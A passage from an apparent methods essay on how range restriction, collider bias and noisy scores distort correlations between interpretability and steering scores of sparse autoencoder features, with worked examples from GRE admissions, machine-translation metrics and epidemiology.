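Suppose a selector correlates 0.6 with steering and is related to interpretability only through steering. Keeping the top 10% of features by this selector lowers the correlation between interpretability and steering from 0.45 to 0.39, whereas selecting on steering itself lowers it to 0.20. The drop is smaller because a selector that tracks steering imperfectly restricts its range less. Among the kept features, the selector correlates 0.11 with interpretability and 0.29 with steering, and the formula returns the original 0.45. This case matters because researchers use an easy-to-measure selector to avoid measuring steering for every feature.

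The correction is also practical, because all it needs from the discarded features is the selector's spread before selection. Wang and colleagues report that for Gemma-2-2B, scoring one SAE for interpretability takes about 8 minutes, while the steering evaluation takes about 15 hours. A team could therefore compute Delta Token Confidence for all 16,384 features to get that spread, and measure steering only for the features it keeps.

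Range restriction is hardest to correct when nobody recorded the variable used for selection, as when a researcher picks features that "look promising". In 2004 Hunter and Schmidt proposed a correction for this, known as Case IV. *Revisiting Case IV* criticizes it for relying on the untestable assumption that the unrecorded variable has no partial correlation with the outcome.

| Basis of selection | Needed from before selection | Main assumption about selection |
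|---|---|---|
| One of the two scores | Standard deviation of that score | Nothing else affected the choice |
| A recorded third quantity | Standard deviation of that quantity | Nothing else affected the choice |
| An unrecorded third quantity | Standard deviation and reliability of the predictor | The selector is related to the outcome only through the predictor |

If even the standard deviation before selection is missing, one can estimate it from the kept cases by assuming a particular distribution. In *Robustness of Two Formulas to Correct for Pearson Correlation*, Tran used simulations to compare a correction of this type with Thorndike's. Thorndike's was more accurate, as expected, but the alternative was still worthwhile in most situations, except under some non-normal distributions.

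### Where the formulas break down

Thorndike's correction for direct restriction gives the right answer when two conditions hold. The regression on the selected variable must be linear with equal scatter throughout, and selection must depend on that variable alone (Gross and Fleischman, *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*). Earlier research had examined what happens when one condition fails, but Gross and Fleischman considered it more realistic that both would. There is reason to doubt that feature scores meet either condition.

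The correction first assumes that interpretability and steering have a straight-line relationship. Suppose instead that interpretability rises with steering up to a moderate level and is then flat. Among the best steering features the correlation is zero, and the correction multiplies it by u, so the result is zero whatever the correlation in the full set. That is wrong as an estimate for the full set, but it correctly describes the effective features. By the definitions used here, this would be a real divergence, and "correcting" it away would hide it.

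Wang and colleagues look for features with a large Delta Token Confidence in either direction, so strongly negative and strongly positive values can both mark a good steering feature. If steering depends only on the size of the change, its correlation with the signed value may be close to zero, and the formula for indirect restriction would make almost no correction, so the researcher would have to use the absolute value instead.

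Unequal scatter is harder to notice. Suppose the variance of interpretability around the line is twice as large among the top 10% of steering features as in the full set. The correlation in the top group would be 0.14 or 0.15 instead of 0.20, and Thorndike's formula would correct it only to 0.34.

Both scores also have hard limits. The judge can get at most 14 out of 14 windows right, so features with good descriptions cluster at 0.93 and 1.00. If most of the strong steering features score in that range, the test can't separate very good descriptions from perfect ones, which lowers the correlation. No correction based on the spread of steering scores can recover differences that the interpretability test didn't measure.

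Steering scores cluster at the low end, because a single rating of 0 from the judge makes the whole score 0. This changes how much variance selection removes. If 80 of 100 features score 0 and the other 20 are spread evenly between 0.25 and 1.25, the average is 0.15, about what Wang and colleagues found before selection. Keeping the top 20 removes only 22% of the variance, compared with 78% for a normal distribution, because most of the variation was already among the good features. With a linear relation and equal scatter, a correlation of 0.45 would fall only to 0.41. Keeping the top ten would remove about 80% of the variance and lower the correlation to 0.22. The share of features kept is therefore a poor guide to the amount of restriction, and a study that filters features should report the standard deviation of their scores before and after.

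### Graduate admissions

Small wrote about range restriction in response to a dispute over the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), standardized tests for admission to American graduate schools. An influential study of astronomers who had won prize fellowships found that their scores on the physics test varied widely, and concluded that the test did not predict success effectively. The American Astronomical Society then urged departments to drop the GRE or give it less weight. But meta-analyses of much broader groups of students had found that scores predicted performance, with a correlation of about 0.5 between subject test scores and faculty ratings.

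Small simulated students with two independent traits, a GRE score (x) and research experience (y). Their performance in graduate school was

P = √(1 + xy) + noise

Each trait explained about a quarter of the variation in performance, and noise explained the other half. In one simulation, Small admitted every student and then looked only at those who had performed best, much as in the astronomy study. The table compares the correlation between GRE score and performance with the value the formula for r′ predicts.

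| Students kept | Correlation in simulation | Prediction from formula |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | |
| Top 5% | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Top 2% | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Top 1% | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The formula comes close even though performance in the simulation is not exactly normal or linear. The GRE matters just as much for the top 1% as for everyone else, since the same equation produced all the students, yet its correlation with performance is less than half as large in the top 1%. Small built the GRE's importance into the simulation, so the simulation can't settle whether the real test predicts success, but it does show that correlations among prizewinners would be weak even if the test predicted success fairly well.

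The other simulations selected students before they started, on various combinations of the two traits, and admitted 23% of them.

| Admission rule | GRE and performance | Experience and performance |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Product of the traits (the true model) | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Equal cutoffs on both traits | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Sum of the traits, equal weights | 0.20 | 0.19 |
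| Sum of the traits, GRE counted double | 0.03 | 0.43 |

When the committee gave the GRE double weight, the GRE's correlation with performance nearly disappeared among the admitted students, while experience kept most of its correlation. In the lower half of that group, the GRE correlated negatively with performance, at −0.30. Small attributes this to students who got in on high scores despite having little research experience. Selecting on a mixture of traits can reverse a correlation's sign, which selecting on performance alone cannot do. Small also simulated a committee that used cutoffs, with the GRE cutoff twice as high as the one for experience. Among the students admitted this way, performance had a correlation of 0.25 with the GRE and 0.54 with experience. Both rules that favoured the GRE made it look much less important than experience, although the two traits mattered equally.

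### A precedent in machine translation

Machine translation researchers have debated a case much like that of the SAEs. They judge translation systems with automatic metrics such as BLEU, which counts the short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. At WMT, an annual competition, researchers compare these metrics with human ratings of the same systems.

*Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2019) reports a correlation of 0.97 between BLEU and human ratings across all the English–German systems. When the organizers kept only the ten best systems, the correlation dropped below 0.5, and for the best six or four it was negative. Six other language pairs showed a similar downward trend. Ma and colleagues concluded that BLEU was no longer reliable for judging the best systems. But several language pairs had no strong decline, and for English–Chinese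 the correlation rose as the weaker systems were removed.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, disputed this conclusion because the number of systems shrinks along with the range of quality, so the last correlations in the series use only four systems. To separate the two effects, they kept the number of systems fixed and moved a window from the worst systems to the best. With windows of four, the correlations varied widely at every level of quality. For German–English, BLEU correlated perfectly with the human ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth, but had a correlation of −1 for the top four. If metrics failed on excellent translations, the correlations should also decline most in the language pairs whose systems were closest to human quality. Of the four such pairs, the correlation declined in two, stayed level in one and improved in one, while it declined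 for English–Kazakh even though the best systems there were far from human quality.

Mathur and colleagues considered outliers a more serious problem. The English–German competition had 22 systems, two of which stood far apart from the rest. Without those two, BLEU's correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.81. The correlation for YiSi-2, a metric that compares the translation directly with the source text, fell from 0.92 to −0.01. Its high correlation had come almost entirely from giving low scores to obviously bad systems.

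The formula for r′ supports Mathur and colleagues on this point. If the 22 systems had followed a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.97, the correlation should still have been about 0.92 for the top ten and 0.87 for the top four, because range restriction has less effect on very strong correlations. Ordinary range restriction therefore can't explain a drop from 0.97 to below 0.5. Starting from the correlation of 0.81 without outliers, the formula predicts about 0.64 for the top ten, and with only ten systems the 95% interval around that runs from roughly 0 to 0.9. An inflated starting value, a narrower range and a small sample are enough to explain the English–German figures. Mathur and colleagues thought there was too little data to tell whether metrics were reliable among the best systems.

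Noise in the human ratings could also be part of the problem. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, note that human ratings of a system are right on average but vary a good deal from sample to sample, whereas metrics are biased but vary less. When two systems are nearly equal, a metric can be better at identifying which one is ahead. In the 2020 competition, most metrics disagreed with the human raters about two systems, and a second round of human evaluation agreed with the metrics. Overall, though, metric bias was a bigger problem than noise. BLEU picked the wrong system in about 14% of pairs, and Wei and Jia attributed nearly 13 of those 14 percentage points to its bias.

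Later data allowed a better test because they covered thousands of individual translations instead of a handful of systems. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) measured how well metrics rank different translations of the same sentence, first for all translations and then only for sentences whose translations all had no major errors, with matched sample sizes. Every metric's correlation fell, but none became negative.

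| Metric | All translations | High-quality translations |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| COMET | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.46 | 0.37 |

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the correlations fell because the high-quality translations have human scores in a narrow range, with many ties. This is range restriction, and COMET's fall from 0.46 to 0.20 is about what the formula gives for keeping the top 10% of a normal distribution. But restriction can't be the whole explanation, because under the simple formula, metrics that start with the same correlation and go through the same selection should end up with the same correlation. The last three metrics in the table all start at 0.46 and end at 0.20, 0.25 and 0.37. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to find specific errors, seems to be better than COMET at telling good translations apart, a difference that doesn't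 show up in the correlations across all translations. Part of its advantage may come from handling ties better, since Agrawal and colleagues say that metrics that predict errors are better at giving equal scores to translations of equal quality.

A similar comparison would be informative for features. If two interpretability scores predicted steering equally well across all features, but only one stopped predicting it among the best features, range restriction alone would not explain the failure.

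### Why this does not explain the result for the 90 SAEs

At first sight, range restriction fits the study by Wang and colleagues very well. Their original tau of 0.298 converts to a correlation of 0.45, the value used in the examples above. Keeping only the top 10% of a normal distribution would lower that correlation to 0.20, or a tau of roughly 0.13, which is well inside the interval around the tau of 0.082 they found after selection.

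The match is a coincidence, because the study did not restrict the range of either variable across SAEs. Range restriction requires the same two variables measured on fewer cases. Wang and colleagues replaced one variable with a new one and kept all 90 SAEs and their interpretability scores, so the variance of interpretability did not change.

The new steering scores were not bunched together either. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages for the five SAE designs were much further apart after selection than before. Thorndike's formula has no meaning here, since it compares the spread of one variable before and after selection, and the steering scores before and after are two different variables. If the formula were applied anyway, and the overall spread had grown as the averages did, u would be less than 1 and the formula would lower the correlation further instead of restoring it.

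Choosing the best features in each SAE narrows the range of steering scores within that SAE. If this raised every SAE's average by the same amount, the correlation across SAEs would not change, because adding a constant to all 90 scores changes neither tau nor Pearson's r. The correlation fell because some SAEs gained much more than others and the gains did not track interpretability, a pattern that range restriction does not explain.

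Range restriction does occur in one part of the study, the comparison of SAEs with the same sparsity target. Sparser SAEs have higher interpretability scores, so these groups span a narrower range of interpretability. This probably contributes to their lower average tau of 0.17. But the groups contain the same SAEs before and after selection, so range restriction can't explain the further fall from 0.17 to 0.10.

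The range restriction formulas apply directly to studies that filter single features and then correlate their scores. In these studies, a correlation of 0.20 among the top tenth of features would be no evidence that interpretability matters less for effective features than for the rest. A correlation close to zero in a large filtered sample would be harder to explain by range restriction, and selecting on steering alone could not produce a clearly negative correlation if the relation is linear.

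## Selecting on a third variable: collider bias and negative correlations

Selecting features on a third quantity, unlike selecting on steering itself, can make the correlation between interpretability and steering negative among the selected features even when it is positive across all features. This can happen when interpretable features and strong steering features both tend to rank high on that quantity.

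In an invented set of 1,000 features, 200 are easy to describe and 100 steer well. The two properties are unrelated, so 20 features have both. A researcher puts the 280 features with at least one of the properties into a public gallery. Of the 200 describable features in the gallery, 10% steer well, the same share as among all 1,000. But the other 80 all steer well, because they would not be in the gallery otherwise. Within the gallery, the correlation between the two properties is −0.85, and a visitor might conclude that describable features steer poorly.

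This is Berkson's paradox, after the statistician Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946 using hospital patients. Patients without diabetes must be in hospital for some other reason, such as gallbladder disease. Gallbladder disease will therefore be more common among patients without diabetes than among those with it, even if the two diseases are unrelated in the general population. As a causal diagram, the gallery looks like this:

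describable → in the gallery ← steers well

In a causal diagram, a collider is a variable with arrows pointing into it from two causes. It creates no association between those causes unless we select on it. Collider bias is the distortion that this selection produces.

*Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) shows that the distortion can go in either direction. One example comes from a long-running study of families in south-west England, which had a sub-study of 1,018 mother-child pairs who had given enough DNA samples. Mothers who had smoked were less likely to be in the sub-study, and mothers with a degree were more likely. In the full study, a genetic score for smoking had no association with having a degree. In the sub-study, mothers with a genetic score one standard deviation higher had 20% higher odds of having a degree. The interval runs from 2% to 41%, so chance may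 have contributed, but collider bias would produce an association in this direction, because smokers who got into the sub-study tended to have another trait that made inclusion more likely, such as a degree.

Selection makes two unrelated scores negatively correlated when a high value of one can make up for a low value of the other. If the gallery instead set separate minimums for the interpretability score and the steering score, unrelated scores would stay unrelated among the features that passed, because clearing one cutoff has nothing to do with how far a feature exceeds the other.

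### The correlation among the selected features

As before, M is interpretability, S is steering and Z is the selector, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If all three are normally distributed, each score splits into a part that follows the selector and a remainder:

M = r_MZ Z + a

S = r_SZ Z + b

The remainders a and b are unrelated to Z, but they can be correlated with each other. Their covariance is r_MS − r_MZ r_SZ. Keeping only features with high Z removes a share k of the variance of Z and leaves a and b alone, so among the features that remain:

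covariance of M and S = r_MZ r_SZ (1 − k) + (r_MS − r_MZ r_SZ) = r_MS − k r_MZ r_SZ

variance of M = 1 − k r_MZ²

variance of S = 1 − k r_SZ²

The correlation after selection is

r′ = (r_MS − k r_MZ r_SZ) / √((1 − k r_MZ²)(1 − k r_SZ²))

This formula is Thorndike's correction for indirect range restriction, used here to go from all cases to the selected ones. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) gives the version that goes from the selected cases to all cases, and notes that it assumes a linear relation and equal scatter. If the selector is the steering score, then r_SZ = 1 and r_MZ = r_MS, and the formula reduces to the one for direct range restriction.

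With a normally distributed selector, k approaches 1 as the selection gets stricter, and the formula approaches

(r_MS − r_MZ r_SZ) / √((1 − r_MZ²)(1 − r_SZ²))

This is the partial correlation between interpretability and steering with the selector held fixed. Very strict selection amounts to comparing features with nearly the same Z. The correlation approaches this value slowly, though, since k is 0.83 for the top 10% and only 0.90 for the top 1%.

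The table gives the correlation between interpretability and steering for four selectors.

| Selector | All features | Top 50% | Top 10% | Top 1% | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to interpretability, 0.6 with steering | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 with interpretability, 0.6 with steering | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 with interpretability, 0.8 with steering | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.26 |
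| Equal-weight sum of two unrelated scores | 0 | −0.47 | −0.71 | −0.82 | −1 |

A selector that is unrelated to interpretability raises the correlation. It removes variation in steering that interpretability could not have predicted, so interpretability accounts for a larger share of what is left. A selector that correlates moderately with both scores lowers the correlation to 0.27. With correlations of 0.7 and 0.8, the relation disappears at the top 10%:

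r′ = (0.45 − 0.83 × 0.56) / √(0.59 × 0.47) = −0.03

Nothing about the features has changed in this last case, and interpretability still has a correlation of 0.45 with steering across the full set.

Selecting on the sum of two unrelated scores is the extreme case, because a feature that is low on one score must be high on the other to be selected. If two features have the same sum, the one with the higher interpretability score must have the lower steering score, which is why the correlation approaches −1 as selection gets stricter. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* simulates 1,000 medical school applicants whose test scores and school grades are unrelated. Among the 20% with the highest sums, the correlation was −0.71. The formula gives −0.64, and a difference of that size is unremarkable with 200 people.

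A researcher calculates a sum from its parts, so the sum isn't strictly an effect of them. *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (2026) argues that "collider bias" is therefore too narrow a name, because holding a variable fixed can also create correlations when the link is logical and not causal. The formula is the same for both kinds of link.

A positive correlation turns negative when

k × r_MZ × r_SZ > r_MS

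If the correlation starts at 0.45 and selection keeps the top 10%, the product of the selector's correlations with the two variables must exceed 0.54 to reverse it. If those two correlations are equal, each must be above 0.74. When the starting correlation is 0.10, two correlations of 0.35 are enough, so weak correlations are much easier to reverse than strong ones. The "obesity paradox" may be a real-world example of such a reversal. Obesity raises mortality in the general population but often appears to lower it among people with chronic diseases, and *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* mentions collider bias as a suggested explanation.

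If the selector correlates positively with one score and negatively with the other, the product of those two correlations is negative, and selection raises the correlation between the scores. This seems to have happened with smoking and education in the English sub-study.

The bias can also be very small. Munafò and colleagues simulated a population of nine million people, of whom about 500,000 took part in a study. In the scenario with the strongest selection, a true slope of zero was estimated as −0.008. Participation depended only moderately on the variables involved, and one of the two variables being compared affected it only indirectly. A selector can therefore be a collider without explaining a vanished correlation, because the size of the bias depends on the size of r_MZ and r_SZ.

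### Three causal stories behind a near-zero correlation

Suppose a researcher selects features by their effect on the next token and finds almost no correlation between interpretability and steering among them. At least three causal structures could produce this:

collider: interpretability → selector ← steering

mediator: interpretability → selector → steering

common cause: interpretability ← selector → steering

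Because the scores themselves don't cause anything, "interpretability" here means whatever makes a feature easy to describe, such as responding to a single concept. "Steering" means whatever lets the feature change the text, such as an output direction that later layers respond to.

If the selector is a collider, the near-zero correlation is a selection artifact, and its value depends on the cutoff. With selector correlations of 0.7 and 0.8, the correlation between interpretability and steering is 0.15 in the top half, −0.03 in the top tenth and −0.11 in the top hundredth. In the top 15% it would be almost exactly zero, but only by coincidence. Among features with the same selector value, the more describable ones would in fact steer slightly worse on average, but this would not be a reason to make features harder to describe.

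This can happen even when the selector is not an effect of steering, as long as the two share an unobserved cause. *When less conditioning provides better estimates* gives an example from research on how education passes from parents to children. A mother's education can affect whom she has children with, and therefore the father's education. Unobserved traits of the father can affect both his education and the child's. Comparing only families with equally educated fathers then creates a link between the mother's education and those traits, which distorts the estimate of how her education affects the child's. Delta Token Confidence, the change in the model's certainty when a feature is amplified, could be a collider in the same way. A feature's strong influence on the model's output could raise both this measure and its steering score, even though the measure is not a result of the steering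 test.

If the selector is a mediator, features that are easier to describe steer better because they have a larger effect on the next token. For example, a feature that responds to one concept might promote a coherent set of words, while one that mixes concepts might promote words that partly cancel out. When the entire effect runs through the selector, r_MS equals r_MZ × r_SZ, so correlations of 0.6 and 0.75 would produce the original 0.45. Selection would then lower the correlation to 0.23 in the top half, 0.12 in the top tenth and 0.08 in the top hundredth, approaching zero as selection gets stricter.

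In that case, interpretability would add no information once the selector is known, so an engineer who has computed the selector for every feature could skip the interpretability test when choosing features for steering. But interpretability would still matter for training SAEs, because making features more describable would increase their effect on the next token and so improve steering. Someone who took the near-zero correlation as proof that interpretability is irrelevant would give up a training method that works.

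The statement is also true if the selector is a common cause, or a good measure of one. A feature that closely matches a concept the model uses might, because of that match, be easy to describe and steer well. The engineer could again skip the interpretability test, but here training for describable features would improve steering only if it also brought them closer to the model's concepts.

Correlations can't distinguish a mediator from a common cause, because both predict the same correlation at every cutoff. That requires changing one of the variables, for example by training SAEs to have more describable features and measuring whether those features steer better. A collider is easier to recognize because the correlation usually passes through zero or levels off at a nonzero value as the cutoff gets stricter, whereas with a mediator or a common cause it settles at zero. Seeing this difference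 would take at least a few hundred selected features, since correlations of −0.11 and 0.08 are hard to tell apart with fewer.

Delta Token Confidence may be only a rough measure of a feature's influence, because it comes from a single phrase and a feature's effect can depend on the context. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same features in many contexts and found that few of them changed the model's output in a consistent direction. If so, features with the same Delta Token Confidence still differ in influence, and some correlation between interpretability and steering would remain among them even if influence were the only link between the two.

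### Features chosen for display

Papers about SAEs usually illustrate them with features that are both easy to describe and effective. If authors judge by overall impression, an especially clear description can compensate for mediocre steering, so the choice works much like selecting on the sum of the two scores. If the scores were unrelated, their correlation among the top 1% by sum would be −0.82. A collection of published examples could therefore suggest a strong trade-off where none exists. The same applies to selecting on something further downstream, such as how often other researchers have cited a feature.

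This kind of selection also affects correlations with other outcomes. In the simulated medical school, the entrance test correlated 0.57 with later success among all applicants, but only 0.37 among those admitted. Similarly, a researcher who used published examples to test whether interpretability predicts usefulness for monitoring would probably underestimate the correlation.

Some studies use separate filters. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first keeps the 300 features with the largest increase in how often they are active on prompts for a given task compared with neutral prompts. It then discards those that barely change the model's output probabilities when amplified, before calculating correlations with how easily the remaining features steer. If the two filtering quantities are unrelated to begin with, separate cutoffs cannot create a trade-off between them. But each filter can still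 act as a collider for other properties that influence it, so the correlations describe the features that passed both filters and may not hold for the whole SAE.

### Selectors that keep both tails

The values of k so far assume that researchers keep the features at the top of a normal distribution. But Wang and colleagues drew candidate sets from both ends of the Delta Token Confidence ranking, so pooling the selected features from all 90 SAEs would probably give large changes in both directions.

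The formula for r′ still works in such cases if k comes from the actual variances:

k = 1 − (variance of Z among kept features / variance of Z among all features)

Keeping only the two ends of a distribution increases its variance. For the top 5% and bottom 5% of a normal distribution, the variance is 4.4 times the original, so k is about −3.4. A negative k reverses the effect of selection. If the selector has correlations of 0.7 and 0.8 with the two scores, the scores' correlation with each other rises from 0.45 to 0.81. If the selector is the sum of two unrelated scores, their correlation rises from 0 to 0.63. Most of the remaining features are high on both scores or low on both.

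This calculation assumes that steering improves steadily as the selector increases. If features in both tails steer well, the relevant quantity is the size of the change. Selecting on size is again one-sided, but size is not normally distributed, so k is different. The table shows how much this matters. In every row, the researcher keeps 10% of the features, and the quantity in the first column has correlations of 0.7 with interpretability and 0.8 with steering.

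| Quantity used as Z | Features kept | k | Correlation after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed change, normal | Top 10% | 0.83 | −0.03 |
| Signed change, normal | Top 5% and bottom 5% | −3.39 | 0.81 |
| Size of a normally distributed change | Largest 10% | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Size of change, exponential distribution | Largest 10% | 0 | 0.45 |

If the selector has an exponential distribution, selection has no effect on the correlation. The values above any cutoff have the same variance as the full distribution, so the correlation no longer approaches the partial correlation as selection gets stricter. Wang and colleagues' histograms of Delta Token Confidence show most features bunched near zero, with tails on both sides. The effect of selection would depend heavily on whether those tails are closer to normal or exponential, and a study can settle this by reporting the variance of its selector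 before and after selection.

### The correlations nobody has reported

To find out whether collider bias weakens the relation between interpretability and steering among features chosen by Delta Token Confidence, one needs three correlations across unselected features: interpretability with the size of the change in token confidence, steering with the size of that change, and interpretability with steering. They should be calculated within each SAE so that differences between SAEs don't affect them.

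Wang and colleagues do not report how their selector, Delta Token Confidence, correlates with interpretability or steering scores across individual features, and no other study seems to have done so. They could calculate these correlations from their existing 90 samples of 100 features, which include all three measures for each feature.

The missing numbers can't be derived from theory. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that statistics of a feature's activations on ordinary text do not, in general, determine the effect of changing those activations. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the feature ranked first by its activations barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose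 this example for its contrast after seeing the results, so it shows that such a mismatch can happen but not how often.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) made the closest published measurements in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, which introduced the output score. They took 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma models and listed the 20 tokens that each feature's output direction most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how strongly amplifying the feature promotes tokens on the list. Features rarely scored high on both.

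If interpretability and Delta Token Confidence were negatively related in the same way, selection should have strengthened the correlation between interpretability and steering. For example, if Delta Token Confidence had a correlation of −0.3 with interpretability and 0.6 with steering, the correlation between interpretability and steering would rise from 0.45 to 0.74 among the top 10% of features. But Arad and colleagues' result is weak evidence for a negative relation, because two scores that are each rarely high will rarely be high together even if they are unrelated. Much of the pattern also reflects differences between layers, since input scores were high in the early layers and output scores in the late ones. Both were low in the middle layers, which Wang and colleagues used.

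The input score doesn't measure interpretability either. One late-layer feature promoted "hair" and had an input score of 0, but it could still be easy to describe, for instance if it responds to words that often come just before "hair".

Arad and colleagues provide better evidence that an output-based selector correlates with steering. As they raised the minimum output score, the average number of promoted tokens in the steered text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Some of this increase is built into the method, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens.

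Without the missing correlations, one can still work out how large they would have to be. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* takes this approach to reports that smokers were less likely to catch the virus, using a web tool that searches for patterns of selection strong enough to produce such a finding when smoking has no effect. A rough version is possible for Delta Token Confidence, because keeping the top 10% on a normal selector raises the average steering score by

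r_SZ × 1.755 × standard deviation of steering

In Gemma-2-2B, selection raised the average from 0.133 to 0.328. Wang and colleagues don't give the standard deviation. If it is 0.33, as in the earlier invented example with 80 zero scores out of 100, then r_SZ is about 0.34, and a selector with a correlation of 0.8 would have raised the average to about 0.60.

With k = 0.83 and r_SZ = 0.34, selection could not cancel a starting correlation above 0.28, even if the selector correlated perfectly with interpretability. If the standard deviation were only 0.2, r_SZ would be 0.56 and this limit would rise to 0.46. Both values of r_SZ are probably too high, because Wang and colleagues kept the best-scoring of several sets for each SAE, which inflates the average after selection.

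Collider bias from this selector is therefore an unlikely explanation if interpretability and usefulness have a correlation near 0.45 across individual features before selection. But that figure comes from averages over 100 features, and the correlation across individual features could be much lower. If it is about 0.10, a selector that correlates at 0.35 with interpretability would be enough to remove it.

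Collider bias doesn't directly explain why tau fell across the 90 SAEs, because it changes the correlation among the cases that remain after selection, and Wang and colleagues kept all 90. The selector could still have lowered tau by helping some SAEs more than others. By the formula for the average, an SAE gains more from selection when Delta Token Confidence is a better guide to steering or when its steering scores vary more. If SAEs with less describable features tend to gain more, they would catch up with the others, and the correlation across SAEs would fall. Calculating r_SZ separately for each SAE and comparing it with the SAE's interpretability score would show whether this happened.

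## Noisy scores, best-of-several selection and percentage gains

Wang and colleagues measured each SAE less precisely after selecting features, because they averaged the steering score over the best-scoring set of at most 20 features instead of over 100. A less precise score correlates less with everything, including interpretability. The correlation across the 90 SAEs could therefore have fallen even if the more interpretable SAEs still had better top features.

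### How noise weakens a correlation

Suppose each observed score is a true value plus noise. "True" here only means the average one would get by repeating the test endlessly with new texts or prompts. If the noise in the two scores is unrelated to the true values and to the noise in the other score, it adds nothing to their covariance, but it does add to both variances. Reliability is the share of a score's variance that comes from true values, and

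observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of M × reliability of S)

Noise in the scores makes a correlation look weaker than it is, which statisticians call attenuation. With reliabilities of 0.70 for interpretability and 0.80 for steering, a true correlation of 0.60 appears as 0.45, which is also what the original tau of 0.298 converts to. If the reliability of the steering score drops to 0.20, the same true correlation appears as 0.22.

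Noise of this kind pulls a correlation towards zero but can't reverse it. Errors that the two scores share, such as a bad description that lowers both, can make the observed correlation too high.

### Fourteen windows per feature

If the judge has a probability p of being right on each of the 14 windows in the interpretability test, the standard error of a feature's score is

√(p(1 − p) / 14)

For p = 0.85 this is 0.095, so a feature that scores 0.86 could easily score 0.79 or 0.93 on new windows. If two features have true accuracies of 0.80 and 0.90, the worse one scores higher 15% of the time, and they tie another 16% of the time.

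The formula treats all 14 windows as equally hard, but ten are random text, which the judge usually gets right for a selective feature. If the judge always gets those ten right and gets the four activating windows right half the time, the expected score is still 0.86 but the standard error falls to 0.071. The real differences between features also shrink, because every score then lies between 0.71 and 1.

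How much the noise matters depends on how much features truly differ. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.08, a standard error of 0.095 gives a reliability of

0.08² / (0.08² + 0.095²) = 0.41

A true correlation of 0.45 with steering would then appear as 0.29, even with a perfect steering test. Averaging over 100 features removes most of this noise. The average has a standard error of about 0.012, so if the SAEs' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.05, the reliability of the measured average is 0.94. Noise in the interpretability score is therefore a serious problem for comparing single features but a small one for comparing SAEs. It also can't explain why the correlation falls after selection, since Wang and colleagues used the same interpretability scores both times.

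Scores bunch together at the top of the scale. A feature whose description is right on 95% of windows gets a perfect score in about half of all tests, and one whose description is right on 99% does so in 87%. Both score 1.00 in 42% of comparisons, so the test often can't tell them apart. Suppose a filter leaves only features with true accuracies spread evenly between 0.93 and 1.00. The standard error falls to about 0.05, but the true differences shrink much more, so reliability is only about 0.15. The test would need many more windows, or harder ones, to rank these features.

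### Selection makes scores less reliable

A test's reliability depends on which features are tested as well as on the test itself. Suppose a steering score has a total variance of 1 across all features and a reliability of 0.80, so 0.80 of the variance comes from real differences in steering ability and 0.20 from noise. Keeping only the top 10% of features by true steering ability removes 83% of the real variance, leaving 0.14, while the noise variance stays at 0.20. Among the remaining features, the same test with the same prompts has a reliability of 0.40.

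Range restriction formulas applied to observed correlations already account for the lower reliability within the selected group, so it is not an additional loss. Anyone correcting a correlation for noise, however, needs the reliability from the selected group, because using the full set's value of 0.80 would make the correction far too small.

For steering, the noise probably grows as well. A feature that almost never works scores 0 on nearly every prompt, so its average is very stable. If a feature scores 1.5 when it succeeds and 0 otherwise, its average over the five test prompts has a standard error of 0.09 if it succeeds on 2% of prompts and 0.33 if it succeeds on 40%. Selection replaces features that almost never work with features that sometimes work, whose five-prompt averages are noisier.

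### How much interpretability scores change on repetition

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured the noise directly in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* by scoring the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They aimed for about 250 features in each of two open models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and used four kinds of interpretability score. Detection, the closest of the four to the SAEBench score, has a judge read a feature's description and decide which texts activate the feature. The table gives the intraclass correlation for detection, which estimates the share of variance due to stable differences between features.

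| What changed between scorings | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Text collection | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw of example texts | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Rewording a description hardly changed the ranking of features, but drawing different example texts from the same collection changed it almost completely. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance. Rankings also agreed poorly between different text collections, but this is easier to justify, since a feature for programming terms may rarely activate on encyclopedia text.

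Most of this variation didn't show in the averages. In Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across five draws while the ranking of individual features changed. The descriptions also stayed similar, so a researcher can't check a score's stability by comparing them. One feature received five nearly identical descriptions, but its score on another test, simulation, ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. In simulation, the judge predicts how active the feature is on each piece of text, and the score is the correlation between those predictions and the feature's actual activations.

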